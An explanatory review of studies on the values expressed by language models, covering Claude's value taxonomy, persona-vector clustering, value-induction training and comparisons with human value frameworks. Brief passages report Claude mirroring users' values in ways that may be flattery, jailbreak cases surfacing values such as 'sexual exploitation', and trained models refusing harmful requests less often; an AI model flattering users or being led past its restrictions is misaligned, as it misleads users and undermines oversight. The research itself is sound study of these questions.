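The extractor found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies, with an average of four per conversation. The top five values account for nearly 24% of all mentions, while three-quarters of the values each appear in less than 0.04% of conversations (about 120 or fewer). These rare values include "filial piety" and "architectural clarity".

To organize them, the researchers built a hierarchy from the bottom up:

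1. Convert each value into an embedding and use K-means clustering to put similar values into neighbourhoods.
2. Have a language model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, and remove duplicates.
3. Assign every value to the category that suits it best.
4. Rename each category to fit what it now contains.
5. Treat the categories as the new values and repeat.

This produced 266 groups, then 26, then five. The researchers finished by reviewing every group and rewriting names that were unclear or inaccurate.

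| Domain | Share of mentions | Some groups within it |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | technical excellence, business effectiveness |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | critical thinking, clarity and precision |
| Social | 21.4% | community bonds, cultural respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | security, protecting vulnerable people |
| Personal | 11.1% | personal growth, emotional depth, pleasure |

The researchers set the procedure to stop at five domains, so that number is their choice rather than a finding. With a target of eight, it would have produced roughly eight. Each domain's share of mentions depends on the same choice. Practical and epistemic values together make up more than half of all mentions, which fits the service-oriented list of common values, but a different grouping of the same 3,307 values could make another domain the largest.

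The rare values were useful for finding faults. "Sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality" each appeared in well under 1% of conversations, and several tended to come from the same kinds of task. The researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions.

### How values change with the task

The values Claude expressed varied a good deal with what users asked for. It emphasized healthy boundaries and mutual respect when giving relationship advice, human agency when discussing technology ethics, historical accuracy when answering questions about contested historical events, and expertise and safety when writing marketing copy for beauty products.

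Huang and colleagues measured these links with a statistic called the adjusted Pearson residual:

*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

*O* is how often a value and a task occur together, *E* is how often they would if they were unrelated, and *p* and *q* are the shares of all observations that involve the value and the task, respectively. Suppose there are 100,000 mentions of values, of which 2,000 come from relationship advice and 500 are of healthy boundaries. If the two were unrelated, 10 of those 500 would be expected to come from relationship advice. If the real number is 60, the residual is 50/√(10 × 0.995 × 0.98), or 16, far above the researchers' significance threshold of 4.33.

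In this invented example, healthy boundaries still make up only 3% of the mentions in relationship advice. A large residual shows that a value is unusually common in a task, not that it is important there. The residual also grows with the amount of data, and would double to 32 with four times as many conversations in the same proportions. The researchers compare residuals across tasks, such as 24.55 for historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events and 20.73 for creative collaboration in science fiction, but a gap of that size could just reflect how many people asked for each task.

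They also conclude that the most common values are the most stable across tasks. They divided the standard deviation of each value's frequency by its average, and transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42) had the lowest ratios. But chance raises this ratio more for rare values, because it affects small counts proportionally more. A value that averages one mention per task will have a ratio of about 1 from chance alone, while one that averages 100 mentions will have a ratio of about 0.1. The calculation therefore exaggerates the contrast between common and rare values. The common ones may still be stable, since it is hard to imagine a task in which an assistant shouldn't be helpful.

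Claude also tends to express the values its users express. When a user expressed professionalism, Claude did too in 69.1% of conversations, compared with 22.9% overall. Claude expressed one of the user's values about 20% of the time when it supported those values, and 1.2% of the time when it strongly resisted them. The researchers leave open how much of this mirroring is appropriate and how much is flattery.

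This dependence on users makes it hard to compare models. Claude 3 Opus seemed to have stronger values than the models in the main sample, because it both supported and resisted users more often. But people used Opus for different things, particularly academic papers and fiction. The picture changes when the comparison covers similar tasks:

| Conversations | Strong support, main sample | Strong support, Opus | Strong resistance, main sample | Strong resistance, Opus |
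|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective ones | 28.2% | 43.8% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 40.2% | 58.7% | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 12.5% | 10.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Opus resisted users about three times as often overall, but slightly less often in both of the matched tasks. Huang and colleagues say that its stronger values persist when they control for the task. This is true of support in creative writing, but the table is not evidence that Opus was inherently more resistant.

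Giving every model the same set of real requests would remove most of this problem. It would also let researchers include models from other developers, which matters because the inventory covers one week of use of one model family. Anthropic has since replaced all of those models.

### Values in everyday dilemmas

The same grouping method gives quite different top-level values when the text is about people's personal choices. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma has two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. GPT-4o labelled each option with the main value behind it, in this case fulfilment and stability. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels, and both accepted 92%.

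This gave 2,288 values, which the researchers grouped into 175, then 33, then four: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. They note that these four correspond closely to the four broad groups on Schwartz's circle and regard this as support for their hierarchy. The support is weaker than it looks, because they had set the number of top-level groups at four, and GPT-4o, which was surely trained on text about Schwartz's theory, proposed the names, three of which include one of his ten values.

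The hierarchy is also less "model-native" than the one from Claude's conversations, because a model only labelled motives in situations that people had described. It is unsurprising that it has nothing like the epistemic domain, since people rarely ask Reddit about conflicts between values such as logical coherence and analytical rigor.

The dilemmas do provide something that a list of values can't. ValueLex treated two words in the same answer as a sign that they belong together. Here, two values appear together because they favour different options, so their joint frequency shows how often people have to choose between them. The commonest conflicts among the 33 middle-level values were:

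| Forum | Dilemmas | Commonest conflict | Second commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's advice | 3,095 | security, respect | security, connection |
| Career advice | 1,760 | stability, growth | security, self-actualization |
| Friendship advice | 484 | security, connection | security, respect |
| Men's advice | 389 | security, respect | security, connection |

Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an option in each dilemma. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged. For each pair of top-level values, the researchers calculated how often a model chose the option linked to one value over the option linked to the other. A value's overall winning rate is the average of its results against the other three. If a model chose growth over security 60% of the time, over achievement 50% and over benevolence 70%, growth's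 overall winning rate would be 60%.

All three models chose Benevolence & Connection least often and favoured Exploration & Growth over it. The researchers report this preference in every forum, though for DeepSeek the difference in the men's forum was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). They worry that advice from models could push many people towards personal development and away from their relationships.

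The result is consistent, but there is no human comparison. Someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship may well have a good reason to end it. If GPT-4o labels leaving as "self-respect" and staying as "loyalty", advice to leave will count as a choice against benevolence, even if most caring friends would give the same advice. Comparing the models' choices with the most popular Reddit replies would show whether the models are unusual.

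### What grouping by meaning leaves out

Both hierarchies group values by what their names mean, so a model that acts on one value in a group may not act on the others. In Huang and colleagues' taxonomy, for example, the group "Autonomy" contains patient autonomy, team autonomy, learner autonomy and anti-authoritarianism. A developer could easily train a model to respect patients' medical choices but firmly correct pupils' mistakes, and patient autonomy and learner autonomy would still be in the same group.

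Schwartz's circle arranges values by how easily people can pursue them together, which is information that dictionaries don't contain. Embeddings are particularly poor at showing conflict between values because opposites tend to appear in similar sentences. For example, "honesty" and "deception" are both used to discuss whether someone told the truth, so an embedding may well place them close together.

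Two of Chen and colleagues' researchers sorted 458 values into the four top-level groups by hand. They agreed on 423, and the automatic grouping matched 96.7% of those. The program therefore sorted the values by meaning much as educated readers would. The test didn't examine the models' choices, so it provides no evidence about motives or about whether a model that favours one value in a group also favours the others.

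ValueLex has the same weakness to the extent that its final clustering depended on embeddings. Huang and colleagues could in principle have checked which values occur together in Claude's replies, but their privacy protections left them only combined statistics, not the values in each conversation. Grouping values by similar meaning may be enough for their purposes, since it lets a safety team browse thousands of values and find the worrying ones. But the grouping is misleading if readers treat its five domains as five things that Claude cares about.

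### Grouping values by the effects of training

Researchers can test whether two values are connected in a model by training it to follow one and checking whether it also starts to follow the other. If it does, the connection is more than a similarity between words. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* to develop ValueMap, which groups values by how models represent them.

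The researchers began with 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work. They then trained four open models, two Olmo and two Qwen, on one value at a time, using two methods. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model sees pairs of responses and learns to prefer the one that fits the value better. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate responses written to follow the value. Only 49 values had enough preference data for DPO, so the comparison covers training on those 49 and testing on all 66.

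The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A judge model scored how far each response followed a value, which gave every model an average between 0 and 1. If the average for value *v* is *a* before training on another value and *a*′ afterwards, the effect is

(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the average rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

Suppose training on honest feedback raises a model's score for avoiding a preachy tone from 0.40 to 0.55. Training closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, so the effect is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. A fall from 0.40 to 0.30 would give −0.10/0.40, or −0.25.

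Training a model on one value also substantially changed its scores for others. When the smaller Qwen model learned a value through DPO, its score for that value rose by an average of 0.33 on this scale, while its scores for other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. The pattern of side effects was similar across models trained with the same method (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94), but less similar between DPO and SFT (0.58 to 0.69). How two values are connected therefore seems to depend more on the training method than on which of these four models learns them, which complicates any single map of model values.

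### Predicting side effects from inside the model

Training a model separately on hundreds of values would be expensive, so Liu and colleagues looked for a cheaper measurement that predicts the side effects. The most successful was the persona vector, which they calculate as follows:

1. Instruct a model to follow a value and collect its responses. Then instruct it to oppose the value and collect those.
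2. Record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for both sets of responses.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers that represents the difference between following the value and opposing it.
4. Compare the lists for two values using cosine similarity.

If a model's activations had two numbers instead of thousands, they might average (5, 3) when the model is honest and (1, 1) when it is dishonest. The difference, (4, 2), is the honesty vector. If the fairness vector is (2, 1), it points in the same direction, so the two have a similarity of 1. A vector of (−1, 2) would have a similarity of 0 to both.

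The best activation-based method reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured side effects. Embeddings of the values' descriptions, the kind of information behind Huang and colleagues' taxonomy, reached 0.05. No similarity measure could have scored much above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and side effects may not be. For example, training for honesty might make a model less tactful even if training for tact doesn't make it less honest.

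This is the strongest evidence here against grouping values by meaning, but a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation in side effects unexplained. Embeddings are only part of the problem, because the same embedding program made considerably better predictions when it was given examples of responses that follow or oppose a value, though they were still worse than those from activations. Much of the missing information seems to be in what a model does when it follows a value, which a short description leaves out.

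Two values in the study show why. One is about acknowledging uncertainty when information may be outdated or specialized, and the other is about answering well-established questions confidently. Their descriptions cover the same topic, but a model that learned to hedge more in the first situation could easily hedge more in the second too.

There are reasons for caution about the measurements. Persona vectors come from models acting under instructions, much like the anchored respondents in GPLA, though Liu and colleagues checked the vectors against the results of training and Ye and colleagues had no equivalent check. But one model, Qwen-3.6-27B, wrote the SFT examples, selected the preference pairs, wrote the test scenarios and judged the responses. If it treats two values as nearly the same, the examples for one will tend to teach the other, and the judge will credit both. Repeating the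 scoring with a judge from another developer would show how many of the side effects remain.

### Attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity

To build the final grouping, Liu and colleagues returned to Claude's conversations. They took the 266 groups from the second-lowest level of Huang and colleagues' taxonomy, had a language model rewrite each as a single disposition, and calculated persona vectors for them in Olmo-3.1-32B-SFT. They then sorted the vectors with k-medoids, which works like K-means except that the centre of each cluster has to be one of the actual values. With the number of clusters set at four, the result was:

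| Cluster | What its values support |
|---|---|
| Attunement | Healthy relationships and users' emotional growth |
| Rigor | Careful reasoning, objectivity and excellent work |
| Stewardship | Society's long-term welfare and the interests of third parties |
| Integrity | Professional norms, codes of conduct and intellectual honesty |

Rigor combines values from the practical and epistemic domains. This model seems to separate doing a task well from reasoning well less clearly than English does.

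The researchers tested the clusters on the original training results. If a grouping is good, values in the same group should have similar side effects. The silhouette score measures this by comparing a value's average distance from its own group (*d*₁) with its average distance from the nearest other group (*d*₂):

silhouette = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / the larger of *d*₁ and *d*₂

Liu and colleagues then calculated how many standard deviations each grouping's average score was above that of random groupings with the same group sizes. ValueMap was 2.61 standard deviations above random, compared with 0.95 for the five domains from Huang and colleagues and 1.62 for LitmusValues, which uses a language model to sort values into 16 categories based on human theories.

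A score of 0.95 is hard to distinguish from chance, so the fact that two values are both "practical" or both "social" is little evidence that training on them has similar effects. ValueMap does better, but its score fell below 2 in two of the eight combinations of model and training method, and in another it barely beat LitmusValues.

The boundaries between the four clusters also depend on the model. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a smaller Qwen model, the similarities between values were much the same, with a correlation of 0.82. Rigor was again a cluster, but some of Qwen's other clusters contained values from two of Olmo's. One would expect this if values form a continuum with few natural gaps, as Schwartz believes human values do. In that case, the positions of values on the map would be more reliable than the cluster boundaries.

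The positions seem to have a practical use. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values and gave each version a conversation containing an earlier reply, presented as its own, that went against its values. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values in the next reply (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions did not significantly correlate with returning to them (0.12).

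### Inducing one value at a time

Arora and colleagues studied the side effects of training models on simpler values, including empathy, creativity and privacy. They extracted values from responses in four existing preference datasets, then built a training set for each of 15 values from pairs in which only one response expressed it. They used DPO to train eight models from three families, including pretrained and post-trained versions. They then had the models write about 212 political issues and extracted the values from that writing.

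Models induced to express one value often expressed others too. Creativity came with innovation, justice with fairness, and honesty with respect and transparency. These pairs are less informative than ValueMap's side effects, because a reader or an extractor could easily apply both words to the same sentence. Some values appeared whichever value the researchers induced. In post-trained models induced to express violence, the most common values were respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice and empathy, which looks like the models' usual behaviour. The published lists rank values by frequency, so they don't show which ones increased.

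It is also unclear how much of the change came from training. The lists describe models that had both DPO and an instruction to express the value. For the two Mistral models, the average share of texts that expressed the intended value was:

| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Post-trained | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

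Training clearly changed the pretrained model, which barely responded to the instruction alone. In all the post-trained models, the instruction produced nearly all of the effect, so their results mostly show which values a model connects when told to express one of them.

More surprisingly, inducing any of the 15 values also made models more validating and more likely to express empathy. On a set of 500 harmful requests, models induced to express empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than before, and those induced to express violence or deception refused less often. Creativity reduced refusals more than either violence or deception did. The meaning of "creativity" gives no reason to group it with those two, but the comparison is uneven because creativity had 30,779 training pairs, deception had 1,780 and violence had 637. The models tested for refusals had also been both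 trained and instructed to express a value, so a model told to be creative may have treated a harmful request as a writing exercise.

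## Whether competence and integrity are dimensions that human frameworks lack

Biedma and colleagues ask whether language models have values beyond those of people, and they answer that models do. Their argument needs four steps:

1. Models describe their values with words such as "accuracy", "transparency" and "confidentiality".
2. These words form dimensions of their own, Competence and Integrity.
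3. Frameworks for human values have no such dimensions.
4. Models therefore hold values that people do not.

The first step is hard to dispute. Tulu 2's list included both competence and integrity, and transparency, clarity and accuracy are among the ten most common values in the Claude conversations that Huang and colleagues studied. The other steps have much weaker support.

### Tracing ValueLex's words through GPLA

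If Competence and Integrity are real dimensions of models' values, their words should stay together when researchers change the method. GPLA allows a check, because Ye and colleagues scored models' advice instead of asking for lists. Nine of ValueLex's published words appear among GPLA's 92 values in almost the same form:

| Word | Dimension in ValueLex | Factor in GPLA | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
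| Accuracy | Competence | Social Responsibility | 0.485 |
| Knowledge | Competence | Social Responsibility | 0.596 |
| Efficiency | Competence | Rule-Following | 0.669 |
| Reliability | Competence | Rule-Following | 0.598 |
| Empathy | Character | Social Responsibility | 0.885 |
| Unbiased | Integrity | Social Responsibility | 0.777 |
| Justice | Integrity | Social Responsibility | 0.746 |
| Accessibility | Integrity | Social Responsibility | 0.729 |
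| Transparency | Integrity | Social Responsibility | 0.708 |

Neither Competence nor Integrity forms a factor of its own. All four Integrity words load on the same factor as empathy, which ValueLex places under Character. Honesty (0.503) and professionalism (0.484), which most people would count as part of integrity, also load on that factor. The Competence words split across factors, with accuracy and knowledge on one and efficiency and reliability on another.

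GPLA has a factor called Self-Competence, but it has little in common with ValueLex's Competence. An ambitious salesman could score high on all six Self-Competence values, including confidence and recognition, while caring little about accuracy.

Some of these loadings are weak. Social Responsibility accounts for 78% of the variation in empathy but only 24% of the variation in accuracy. The published results give each value's loading on one factor only, so accuracy may load almost as strongly on another. Social Responsibility also contains 43 of the 92 values, so any value has a good chance of falling under it.

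GPLA's prompts may also bias its grouping. Several of its anchoring prompts concern care and justice, and a model playing a caring assistant may also write more about transparency and fairness, which would move those words closer to empathy. The mismatch therefore shows that Integrity separates from empathy under one method and not under another, but not that GPLA's grouping is the right one.

A single word can also have different meanings. In GPLA, "unbiased" belongs with equality, while "objectivity" and "neutrality" belong to Rationality. But "unbiased" could fit either group, since an unbiased employer treats applicants equally and an unbiased reporter sticks to the evidence. When a model lists "unbiased" among its values without context, nobody can tell which meaning applies.

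### What recurs across four inventories

The next table matches the dimensions of four inventories by content. ValueLex comes from lists of values, GPLA from advice, the domains in *Values in the Wild* from conversations, and ValueMap from activations inside a model.

| Content | ValueLex | GPLA | *Values in the Wild* | ValueMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for people | Character | Social Responsibility | Social | Attunement |
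| Good work | Competence | Rule-Following, in part | Practical | Rigor |
| Good reasoning | Competence | Rationality | Epistemic | Rigor |
| Honesty and professional conduct | Integrity | Social Responsibility, in part | No separate domain | Integrity |
| Protection from harm | No separate dimension | Opposite end of Risk-Taking | Protective | Stewardship |
| Personal success or growth | No separate dimension | Self-Competence | Personal | Attunement, in part |
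| Novelty and adventure | No separate dimension | Risk-Taking | No separate domain | No separate cluster |

Care for people appears in every column, and so does some concern for good work and careful reasoning, which is one dimension in some inventories and two in others. Integrity is a separate dimension in only two inventories. ValueMap's version is close to ValueLex's, but only Rigor clearly reappeared in the smaller Qwen model.

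The four inventories are also only partly independent. GPLA's initial vocabulary includes the ValueLex words, and ValueMap's final clusters are groups of values from *Values in the Wild*. Even so, good work and good reasoning recur across very different research methods, which is fairly strong support for some version of Competence. There is much less support for Integrity.

### Competence and honesty in human frameworks

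One of the oldest inventories of human values includes items related to competence and integrity, which counts against the claim that human frameworks lack these dimensions. In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), the psychologist Milton Rokeach listed 18 goals in life and 18 ways of behaving. The ways of behaving include capable, honest, responsible, logical and helpful. His survey explains "capable" as competent and effective, and "responsible" as dependable and reliable.

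Rokeach also divided the ways of behaving into two main kinds, moral values and competence values. People feel guilty when they violate a moral value, such as honesty, and inadequate when they fall short of a competence value, such as being logical. This is close to ValueLex's distinction between Integrity and Competence, which came half a century later.

Schwartz's list has most of the same words but groups them differently. "Capable" falls under achievement, while "honest", "responsible", "helpful" and "loyal" fall under benevolence. His refined theory also includes dependability as a narrower part of benevolence. Schwartz has no dimension called integrity, but his benevolence dimension covers caring about being honest and dependable.

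Biedma and colleagues themselves find partial human counterparts for all three of their dimensions. They compare Competence with achievement and power, Character with benevolence and universalism, and Integrity with conformity, tradition and security. They regard Integrity as the most specific to models because it emphasizes ethical and professional standards. The uniqueness claim then rests mostly on a few words, such as "explainability", and a different way of grouping familiar ones. Even "explainability" is a new name for something people have long expected when they ask judges to give reasons and pupils to show their working.

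The ValueLex and GPLA papers both start from words but compare their results with frameworks that psychologists derived from theory. Lexical studies of people would be a closer match. *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle* (De Raad et al., 2016) compares the value taxonomies that such studies produced in the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. If a model's lexical dimensions differ from Schwartz's values, some of the difference may come from the lexical method, in which case it would also appear with human respondents.

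### What people look for in someone they rely on

The closest human match to ValueLex comes from research on trust, which neither team considers. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argue that people judge whether to trust someone by three qualities: ability, meaning the skills needed for the task; benevolence, meaning a wish to do good to the person trusting them; and integrity, meaning that they keep to principles that person finds acceptable.

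The three parts of the model of trust correspond almost exactly to ValueLex's Competence, the social half of Character, and Integrity. A patient, for example, wants a surgeon who can operate, who cares whether the patient recovers, and who won't lie about whether surgery is needed. The model describes how people judge others, whereas Schwartz's theory describes what people want for themselves and the world. ValueLex's dimensions may look unfamiliar beside Schwartz's because they, too, describe how people judge others.

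Competence and warmth also organize people's impressions of each other more generally. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model represents personality traits similarly to people. Volunteers had rated about 2,000 fictional characters on 385 scales, such as warm–cold and vague–precise, and these ratings show which traits people think go together. For each scale, the researchers compared the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B when it wrote as a character at one end and as a character at the other.

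The two patterns of relations between traits correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms. The model's first component, which accounted for 37% of the variation, ran from ignorance and vagueness to knowledge and precision. The second, which accounted for 22%, concerned warmth. In 1968, psychologists had found much the same two axes in people's judgments.

Geng and colleagues studied traits in a single model, so their result doesn't show how models organize values. But it makes it plausible that ValueLex's dimensions come from human language. ValueLex grouped words partly by meaning, so if human language already separates words for competence from words for warmth, a similar division could appear in the inventory regardless of what the models valued.

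### GPLA's factors and Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. They scored the same 693 respondents on Schwartz's ten values and correlated those scores with GPLA's factors. The strongest correlations were:

| GPLA factor | Highest positive correlation | Strongest negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | Benevolence, 0.645 | Power, −0.351 |
| Risk-Taking | Self-direction, 0.595 | Security, −0.779 |
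| Rule-Following | Security, 0.624 | Self-direction, −0.356 |
| Self-Competence | Achievement, 0.655 | Conformity, −0.133 |
| Rationality | Universalism, 0.465 | Hedonism, −0.272 |

Four factors correspond clearly to Schwartz's values, including the one whose name most resembles Competence. Rationality is the exception, since none of its correlations reaches 0.5. The researchers interpret this as a difference between models and people, and add that models tend to be more rational. But reasoning well is an ability, and someone can have it without treating logic as a guiding value.

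The cutoff of 0.5 also makes Rationality look more isolated than it may be. The squares of its correlations with Schwartz's ten values add up to 0.42. If those values were uncorrelated with each other, they would together account for 42% of the variation in Rationality, almost the same as the 43% of Self-Competence that achievement alone accounts for. The ten values do correlate, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A regression on all ten would give it.

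Two features of the design also lower Rationality's correlations relative to the others. First, Self-Competence includes achievement among its six values, so its correlation with Schwartz's achievement comes partly from comparing a value with itself. Risk-Taking likewise includes conformity and tradition at its negative end, but none of Rationality's four values is among Schwartz's ten. Second, an anchoring prompt with an instruction to want success should raise both Self-Competence and achievement, but none of the prompts includes an instruction to value logic or evidence.

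People might produce the same low correlations. A judge and a gambler probably differ in how much they value evidence, and nothing suggests that Schwartz's ten values would fully account for that difference. Without human scores on Rationality, the result shows at most a gap in Schwartz's list, which may exist for people too.

### The test of fit

Ye and colleagues also used confirmatory factor analysis to check which system better reproduces the correlations between values. The analysis produces a measure of misfit, χ². Subtracting the degrees of freedom, *df*, which is the misfit to expect by chance, leaves the excess. Two common scores use this excess:

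CFI = 1 − (χ² − *df*) / (χ²₀ − *df*₀)

RMSEA = √((χ² − *df*) / (*df* × (*n* − 1)))

The zeros mark a baseline in which no values are related, and *n* is the number of respondents. If the baseline has an excess of 10,000 and the proposed system has 3,200, the CFI is 0.68. A better fit has a higher CFI and a lower RMSEA.

| System | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's four broad groups | 0.56 | 0.10 |
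| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPLA's five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| *Usual threshold* | *At least 0.90* | *At most 0.08* |

All three systems miss both the CFI and RMSEA thresholds by a wide margin, which suggests that none of them describes the data well. The researchers conclude that their system fits better, and it does by CFI, but it has the worst RMSEA of the three.

GPLA also had an advantage because the test used GPLA's own list of values. The researchers had chosen GPLA's factors to suit those values, but assigned the values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. As in their reanalysis of ValueLex, they had to put every value in a category, even "evidence-based". The test also treats categories as separate, whereas Schwartz expects neighbouring categories on his circle to blend into each other.

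The published figures suggest a further advantage, which is that GPLA's five factors require fewer estimated quantities than Schwartz's four groups. The researchers report two more scores, AIC and BIC, which penalize a system for each quantity it has to estimate. BIC minus AIC is *k*(ln *n* − 2), where *k* is the number of those quantities and *n* is the number of respondents. With 693 respondents, *k* is about 252 for Schwartz's groups and 194 for GPLA's factors.

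A standard analysis estimates two quantities for each value and one for each pair of factors. For all 123 values in four groups, that gives 2 × 123 + 6, or 252. For 92 values in five factors, it gives 2 × 92 + 10, or 194. So the researchers apparently tested Schwartz's groups on all 123 values, including the 31 they had dropped from their own system. If so, the scores come from different sets of data and shouldn't be compared.

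The researchers held back half of their data to test GPLA, which is good practice. But if they split the 693 respondents at random, nearly every model would appear in both halves under different instructions. It would be much more convincing to hold back whole model families and test both systems on a list of values that neither had influenced.

### The standards of an assistant's job

Even if Competence and Integrity were firmly established as dimensions, they could still be the standards of a job. Developers train models to answer questions accurately, help users and protect private information, and most of ValueLex's prompts point to that job. A human professional with similar duties might list similar values.

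The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, for example, has five fundamental principles: integrity, objectivity, professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour. The first four cover four of the five values that Tulu 2 listed. This is one answer from one model, but professional codes are common online, and a model that answers the question as one about its work could draw on many of them.

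Biedma and colleagues come close to this explanation. They conclude that models' values are more specialized than people's and reflect what people explicitly expect of models. That is a reasonable description of a job, and it doesn't require values that people lack.

Their pretrained models provide the best evidence for it. LLaMA listed family, money and faith rather than professional standards, and the pretrained models' words formed four dimensions resembling the opposite poles of Schwartz's circle of values.

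If Competence and Integrity came from being a language model, pretrained models should have them too, since they have the same architecture and learn from the same kind of text. But the two dimensions seem to appear only after developers train the models as assistants. The four human-like dimensions warrant some caution, because GPT-4 named the groups in this procedure and its training data surely included Schwartz's theory. The change in vocabulary doesn't depend on the names GPT-4 chose, though.

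The comparison can't show whether post-training makes a model care about accuracy in whatever it does or only changes how it answers questions about its values.

Job standards can also be real values. A nurse may start keeping patients' secrets because the hospital requires it and end up keeping everyone's. Under Schwartz's definition, a standard must apply across situations to count as a value. If a model applies a standard of accuracy when answering a history question but not when writing an advertisement, accuracy looks more like a rule for one kind of task. Either way, people have held the same standards for as long as they have had similar jobs.

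### People and models on Schwartz's ten values

Several studies compare people and models on a common scale. *Do LLMs Have Values?* scored 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values. The models' profiles clustered tightly at the edge of the human range.

The researchers measured the distance between groups from both their averages and their spread. For a single value, the squared distance is

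*W*² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where the μs are the averages and the σs are the standard deviations. If two groups have averages 0.6 apart and standard deviations 0.2 apart, *W*² is 0.36 + 0.04, or 0.40, and 90% of it comes from the averages. In the real data, using all ten values, the averages accounted for about 92%. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country.

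This is evidence that models have unusual priorities, but all ten values are human ones. A person who cared a great deal about universalism and hardly at all about tradition would also be far from every national average, and the ten values would still be enough to describe that person. The researchers attribute the cluster to training that makes models stable, controllable tools, which fits the job explanation.

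They also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country. That comparison is less informative because it sets the spread among different people against the spread among one model's repeated answers. One Norwegian's repeated answers would also vary less than the answers of Norwegians as a whole.

### The reasons behind moral judgments

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and language models' free-text judgments of 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Commenters had given 51,776 judgments with reasons. The researchers asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had and to explain each judgment.

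The Kaleido model then extracted values from both sets of explanations. The researchers grouped the 3,783 resulting expressions by meaning, and five annotators revised the groups into 60 values that apply equally to people and models. Nine of the ten commonest values were the same for both. The table gives some of them as shares of all the values mentioned:

| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
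| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| *Ten commonest values together* | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Integrity is nearly as common in people's reasons as in models'. If anything, it is less prominent in models' reasons, where autonomy comes up almost six times as often as integrity, compared with less than twice as often in people's. Competence is absent from both lists of ten, which is unsurprising because few family quarrels are about whether someone is good at their job.

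Models appear to differ from people more in the human values they leave out than in any values they add. Biedma and colleagues also found that sanctity, loyalty, hedonism and tradition had little relevance when they scored models on human frameworks.

The study may exaggerate both the overlap and the narrowness. Kaleido specializes in human values, so it tends to give even unusual considerations familiar names. The narrowness may come partly from comparing thousands of commenters with ten models that answered repeatedly. The commenters had also read the original posts, while the models read versions that GPT-4o mini had made more abstract to prevent recognition. A person who knows that a quarrel was about a child's lunch can raise more considerations. Russo and colleagues could test the effect of this difference by showing the rewritten dilemmas to a new group of people.

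### Ranking the same statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 35 people and 12 models the same task of prioritizing 140 moral statements. The people sorted the statements into nine columns from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of places in each column. This method, called a Q-sort, prevents respondents from rating everything highly. The models ranked the statements, and a program put their rankings into the same columns. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures.

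Factor analysis of the people's sorts identified three viewpoints, which the researchers call Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. They used these to map which statements people treat alike. They then made a similar map for each model and compared its distances between statements with those on the human map. The rank correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.18, so the models' maps had almost nothing in common with the human one.

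That is weaker evidence for a different structure than it sounds, because the two kinds of map measure different things. The human map comes from disagreements between people, while each model's map comes from variation between its own repeated answers. Suppose a model always ranks "tell the truth" and "keep promises" as its top two but sometimes swaps their order. Whenever one goes up, the other goes down, so the two statements will look opposed even though both are the model's highest priorities.

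The method cannot produce a map for a model that always gives the same ranking. Two Qwen models did this even at the higher temperature, and the researchers had to leave their scores undefined. They could avoid this problem by treating the models as respondents and analysing the differences between them, although twelve models would be a very small sample.

The researchers correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it most resembled, a simpler comparison that doesn't have this flaw. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. With 140 statements, a correlation has to exceed about 0.22 to be significant at the 1% level, so most models didn't clearly resemble any of the three viewpoints.

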